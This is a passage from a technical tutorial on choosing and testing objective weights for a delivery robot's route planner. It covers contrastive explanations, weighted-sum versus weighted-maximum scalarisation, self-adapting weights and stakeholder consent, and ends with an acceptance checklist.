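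Testing one trip isn't enough, since a weight that makes no difference to one route may determine the choice of route on another trip. A group can take a sample of typical jobs and count how many of the planned routes change when a disputed weight moves from one person's value to another's.

The same test works for numbers that nobody negotiated. If a designer had set the privacy penalty for route 1–2–5 at 1.5 instead of 2, the robot would take that route even with equal weights. Somebody made up the privacy penalties on this map, so they deserve at least as much suspicion as the weights.

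### Explaining a route by its rivals

Few people can do this arithmetic in their heads. Before building OBJUST, Wohlrab and colleagues interviewed seven people, most of them software professionals or students, and asked them to work out the best path on paper for given weights. None of them could explain the path satisfactorily unless one objective had all the weight.

OBJUST draws the best path for the combined weights next to the best path for each single objective, lists all their costs in a table, and adds a few sentences explaining the choice of path. It also marks the locations where the paths separate or meet. In a pilot study, seven people, four of whom had also taken part in the interviews, tried it on maps of 6 and 37 locations. All seven strongly agreed that it let them accomplish their tasks, and all named the list of costs among their favourite features. Their explanations improved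 with each task, though practice alone could account for some of that.

OBJUST's sentences are contrastive explanations, which explain why one plan was chosen rather than another. Sukkerd and colleagues generate theirs from a template. For each objective, their planner searches for a plan that does noticeably better on that objective and as well as possible on the others. It then reports what the alternative would gain and lose, and that the gain wasn't worth the loss.

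For the robot vacuum, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the explanation could read: "The corridor would save 10 minutes and 6 Wh, but it would add one expected collision. The savings would raise utility by 0.08 and the collision would lower it by 0.32, so I took the detour." A stakeholder who thinks ten minutes should count for more can see which number to question.

Measures with invented units, such as intrusiveness, need different treatment. Sukkerd and colleagues say that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two, instead of reporting an intrusiveness of 2.

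The explanations were tested on 99 people recruited online. Each participant received a set of prices, such as a dollar per second of travel time, and judged for three delivery jobs whether the robot's plan was the best one at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the plan and its expected results, and about half also saw one to three alternatives with contrastive explanations.

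The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8. Sukkerd and colleagues sometimes say that participants who saw them were 3.8 times more likely to be right, which overstates the effect. The probabilities below are a new calculation from their published coefficients, for a typical participant and question.

| Chance of a correct judgement | Robot has the person's priorities | Robot has other priorities |
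|---|---|---|
| Plan and expected results only | 68% | 44% |
| With contrastive explanations | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance at noticing that the robot had the wrong priorities, and they were about as confident as when it had the right ones. So a group shouldn't treat a lack of objections to a route on a map as approval. The participants had an advantage over real stakeholders, because they knew their "own" preferences to the dollar.

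Explaining every action in a mission with hundreds of them would produce far too many explanations. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020) limits explanations to critical states, where the choice of action greatly affects the result. For the vacuum, that would be the junction where the corridor and the detour separate.

### Plans that no weights can reach

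Sometimes a stakeholder asks which weights would produce a particular route, and no weights would. Suppose three plans have the following scores on two objectives.

| Plan | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 |
| Hasty | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The balanced plan totals 0.45 at every weighting. The cautious plan's total equals the safety weight and the hasty plan's total equals the speed weight, and one of those weights is always at least 0.5. The balanced plan therefore loses whatever weights the stakeholders negotiate, although neither of the other plans beats it on both objectives.

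This happens in ordinary route planning. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) give the example of a robot that must pass two obstacles while balancing path length against distance from them. Many good compromise paths run between or around the obstacles, but the weighted sum finds only a few of them, however finely the weights are varied.

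Whether rejecting the balanced plan is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. If they measure value accurately, tossing a coin between the cautious and hasty plans has an expected score of 0.5 on each objective, which is better than the balanced plan's 0.45. A group that still wants the balanced plan considers a score of 0 worse than the scale indicates. The designer can correct the scores or add constraints. Taking the square roots of the scores gives the balanced plan a total of 0.67, so it wins whenever both weights are below 0.67. Requiring at least 0.4 on both objectives leaves only the balanced plan.

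Wilde and colleagues propose changing the formula instead. Their weighted maximum judges a plan by its worst weighted cost and ignores the rest, apart from a small term to break ties:

$$\min_p \left( \max_i w_i c_i(p) + \rho \sum_i c_i(p) \right)$$

It works on costs, so the scores must first be converted to shortfalls, $c_i = 1 - s_i$. With equal weights, the balanced plan has a worst weighted shortfall of 0.275, and the other two have 0.5. The balanced plan remains best as long as neither weight exceeds about 0.645. Any plan that no other plan dominates is best under some choice of weights, which isn't true of the weighted sum.

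This formula also handles the slow and idle robots from the section on scoring better. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the detour ranks first because its worst weighted shortfall is 0.08, compared with 0.095 for the creeping robot and 0.1 for the one that never leaves its dock.

But it can make very bad trades. A plan that scores 0.91 for safety and 0.21 for both speed and energy has a worst weighted shortfall of 0.079, so it beats the detour, which scores 0.9 for safety, 0.4 for speed and 0.5 for energy. The robot would give up about half its speed score and more than half its energy score to gain 0.01 in safety.

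The weights also have a different meaning in a weighted maximum, where a higher weight means less tolerance for a shortfall on that objective. In a weighted sum, they are exchange rates between objectives, which is what swing and trade-off questions elicit. A group therefore can't reuse weights negotiated for one formula in the other, and Wilde and colleagues say that finding suitable weights for the weighted maximum remains a challenge.

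### What the weighted maximum costs to compute

On a map of locations and connections, a planner can quickly find the path with the best weighted sum. Wilde and colleagues prove that finding the path with the best weighted maximum is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large map. Their proof starts from the problem of keeping several of a path's totals under given limits, so planning with constraints on whole routes is no easier in general.

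In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) examine how well a weighted sum can replace a weighted maximum. With $n$ objectives and the same weights, the path that minimizes the sum can have a largest weighted cost up to $n$ times the lowest possible. Choosing different weights for the sum to get closer to that minimum is also NP-hard.

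Their own method starts with a reasonable path, cuts out a stretch of it, and reconnects the ends using an ordinary weighted-sum search with different weights. It repeats this many times and keeps the best complete path. The idea is that a weighted sum can often find compromises for a short stretch that it can't find for the whole trip.

| Simulated task | Exact search | Their method | Average error |
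|---|---|---|---|
| Largest maze, two objectives | 41.4 s | 9.1 s | 0.7% |
| Largest cluttered map, three objectives | 84.5 s | 6.9 s | 2.7% |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, three objectives | 1,048.4 s | 2.7 s | 1.1% |

In a separate test with two objectives and 2,000 random sets of weights, the weighted sum produced 15 different best paths, the exact weighted maximum produced 69, and their method produced 52. With three objectives, the weighted sum produced 37, the exact weighted maximum 74, and their method 53.

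Nine seconds is fine for a robot that plans once before each delivery, but not for one that must replan whenever somebody steps out of a doorway. An office robot may have only a few dozen sensible routes, in which case the planner can score them all under any formula. The group could also look at the routes themselves. Peer and colleagues note that the full set of unbeaten plans is usually too large to show to decision makers, and describe searches that return a small sample containing a close substitute for every omitted plan.

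### When to ask again

The tested function will go out of date, but not every change in the building requires new weights. Suppose the corridor is empty before eight in the morning and its expected collisions fall from 1.25 to 0.1. With the old weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the corridor's utility rises from 0.57 to 0.94 and the robot takes that route. Only the forecast has changed, so the weights, which represent the stakeholders' preferences, can stay the same. Separate weights for different times of day make sense only if a collision itself matters more at some times, such as when children visit.

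If the robot hits more people than predicted, the prediction is likewise the first thing to correct. The weights need revising when the people or their reasons change, for example if a nursery moves in upstairs or the end user loses the contract that set the deadlines. They also need revising when someone reads the explanation of a route and still rejects it, or when a rebuilt corridor makes a previously irrelevant weight decide the route.

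Risk should be on the list too. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) finds that self-adaptive systems rarely use estimated risk in run-time decisions, although risk can change during a system's life. A group could agree to meet whenever the forecast number of collisions on regular routes rises by, say, half.

A tool can also detect when a plan drifts from what people asked for. Shaikh and Goodrich (2020), in *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent*, measure how far a person would have to relax their wishes before a path satisfied them. Suppose the group agreed to a plan that scores 0.9 on safety and 0.4 and 0.5 on two other objectives, and crowding then lowers the safety score to 0.75. In a simple version of the measure, the drift is 0.15. If every score improves, the drift is zero. An earlier measure, based on the angle between the scores people wanted and the scores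 a path achieved, could trigger replanning just because one score had improved.

Shaikh and Goodrich compared the measure's rankings of four paths with those of 47 people, across nine maps. The measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the average human ranks and, on average, 0.71 with individuals' ranks. Nothing moved in any of the maps, so we don't know whether the measure would raise the alarm at the right moment.

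### Systems that change their own weights

Some systems revise their own weights while running, without a stakeholder meeting. *ARRoW* (Bencomo, Garcia Paucar and Yuen, 2019) presents a way to do this using a technique related to AHP. *Requirements-aware Models to Support Better Informed Decision-making for Self-adaptation* (García Paucar, 2019) gives the details for a simulated network that stores copies of data in several places.

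Experts set a minimum probability for meeting each requirement, 0.7 for keeping costs low and 0.9 for being reliable. The software estimates both probabilities at regular intervals. If either is below its minimum, the software fills in a new comparison matrix by itself.

In one example, the estimate for cost is 0.62, which is too low, and the estimate for reliability is 0.94, which is comfortably high, so the software enters a preference of 4 for cost over reliability. This method records preferences as differences, so the entry for reliability over cost is −4. Each weight is the average of its row plus the top value of the scale, which is 8 here. This gives 10 for cost and 6 for reliability, or 0.625 and 0.375 after rescaling.

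Cost gets more weight because the system is currently doing badly on it, even though nobody's preferences have changed. That can be a sensible way to keep a network within its service agreements, where the customer cares about the thresholds. For the robot, a long run without collisions, combined with some late deliveries, would shift weight from safety to speed. The software would overwrite the exchange rate the stakeholders had negotiated, without their agreement.

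*Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Samin, Bencomo and Sawyer, 2022) describes Pri-AwaRE, a system that keeps a separate priority value for each requirement. People can therefore see which priorities the software has tuned, but the tuning is still autonomous. In 2023, Li and colleagues presented a framework for adapting preferences. Wohlrab and colleagues report that this work ended by calling for future research on explaining to users what their preferences do.

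More recent work proposes involving people again. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) want systems to revise ethical preferences during use, within fixed legal and safety limits. For a drone that monitors the environment, for example, aviation rules stay fixed, while the acceptable disturbance to wildlife may depend on the season and the acceptable loss of privacy on whether people live below. They propose that designers specify how the system gathers, updates and enforces preferences, and leave the preferences themselves open. They would also rather negotiate over several values than combine them into one utility function, which is an objection to the whole approach described here. The paper is a research agenda, and they have not built such a system.

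### Who agreed to the new weights

If three people negotiated a safety weight of 0.8 and the robot now uses 0.5, it is hard to say they agreed to what it is doing. Asking them before every change would be impractical, but they could consent in advance to a rule for changing the weights, as Autili and colleagues' proposal suggests.

Such consent means little unless people have seen which routes the rule can lead to. Suppose the rule lets the robot move weight from safety to speed when deliveries are late. With weights of 0.6 for safety, 0.3 for speed and 0.1 for energy, the robot still takes the detour, which scores 0.71 against 0.65 for the crowded corridor. If it moves another 0.1 from safety to speed, it takes the corridor, which then scores 0.69 against 0.66. A stakeholder who agrees to "small adjustments" should know whether they include that second shift. The agreement could allow changes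 that don't affect the usual routes and require a person's approval for the rest.

A robot that weighs its users' arguments, like the one for frailty tests, takes some of its reasons from them, but people who just walk down the corridor have supplied no arguments or weights. Autili and colleagues ask how a system can account for people it affects who cannot or do not take part, and have no answer yet. Someone in the group could represent these people, and hard limits on speed and collisions protect them whatever the weights are.

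Autili and colleagues also want a record of the preferences, constraints and circumstances behind each adaptation. For the robot, this means keeping the old and new weights, the time, the trigger and the routes that changed. Without this record, nobody can tell after an accident whether the robot was following the group's priorities or its own revision of them.

### An acceptance checklist

Before the robot goes into service, the group should be able to answer yes to each of these questions.

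1. When one measure gets worse and the others stay the same, does utility fall?
2. Do the robot that stays in its dock and the one that creeps along both lose to a normal delivery, or break a constraint?
3. In a thousand simulated missions, are there few enough bad ones, as well as an acceptable average?
4. On a sample of typical jobs, does each stakeholder accept the routes that their own weights produce?
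5. Has the group settled every disputed weight that changes a route on those jobs?
6. Are there no jobs on which every stakeholder's own utility function prefers the same other route?
7. Can someone who didn't build the system use its explanations to say why it chose a route, and spot a planner with the wrong weights?
8. Is it written down who may change the weights, what triggers a review, and how to restore the previous version?
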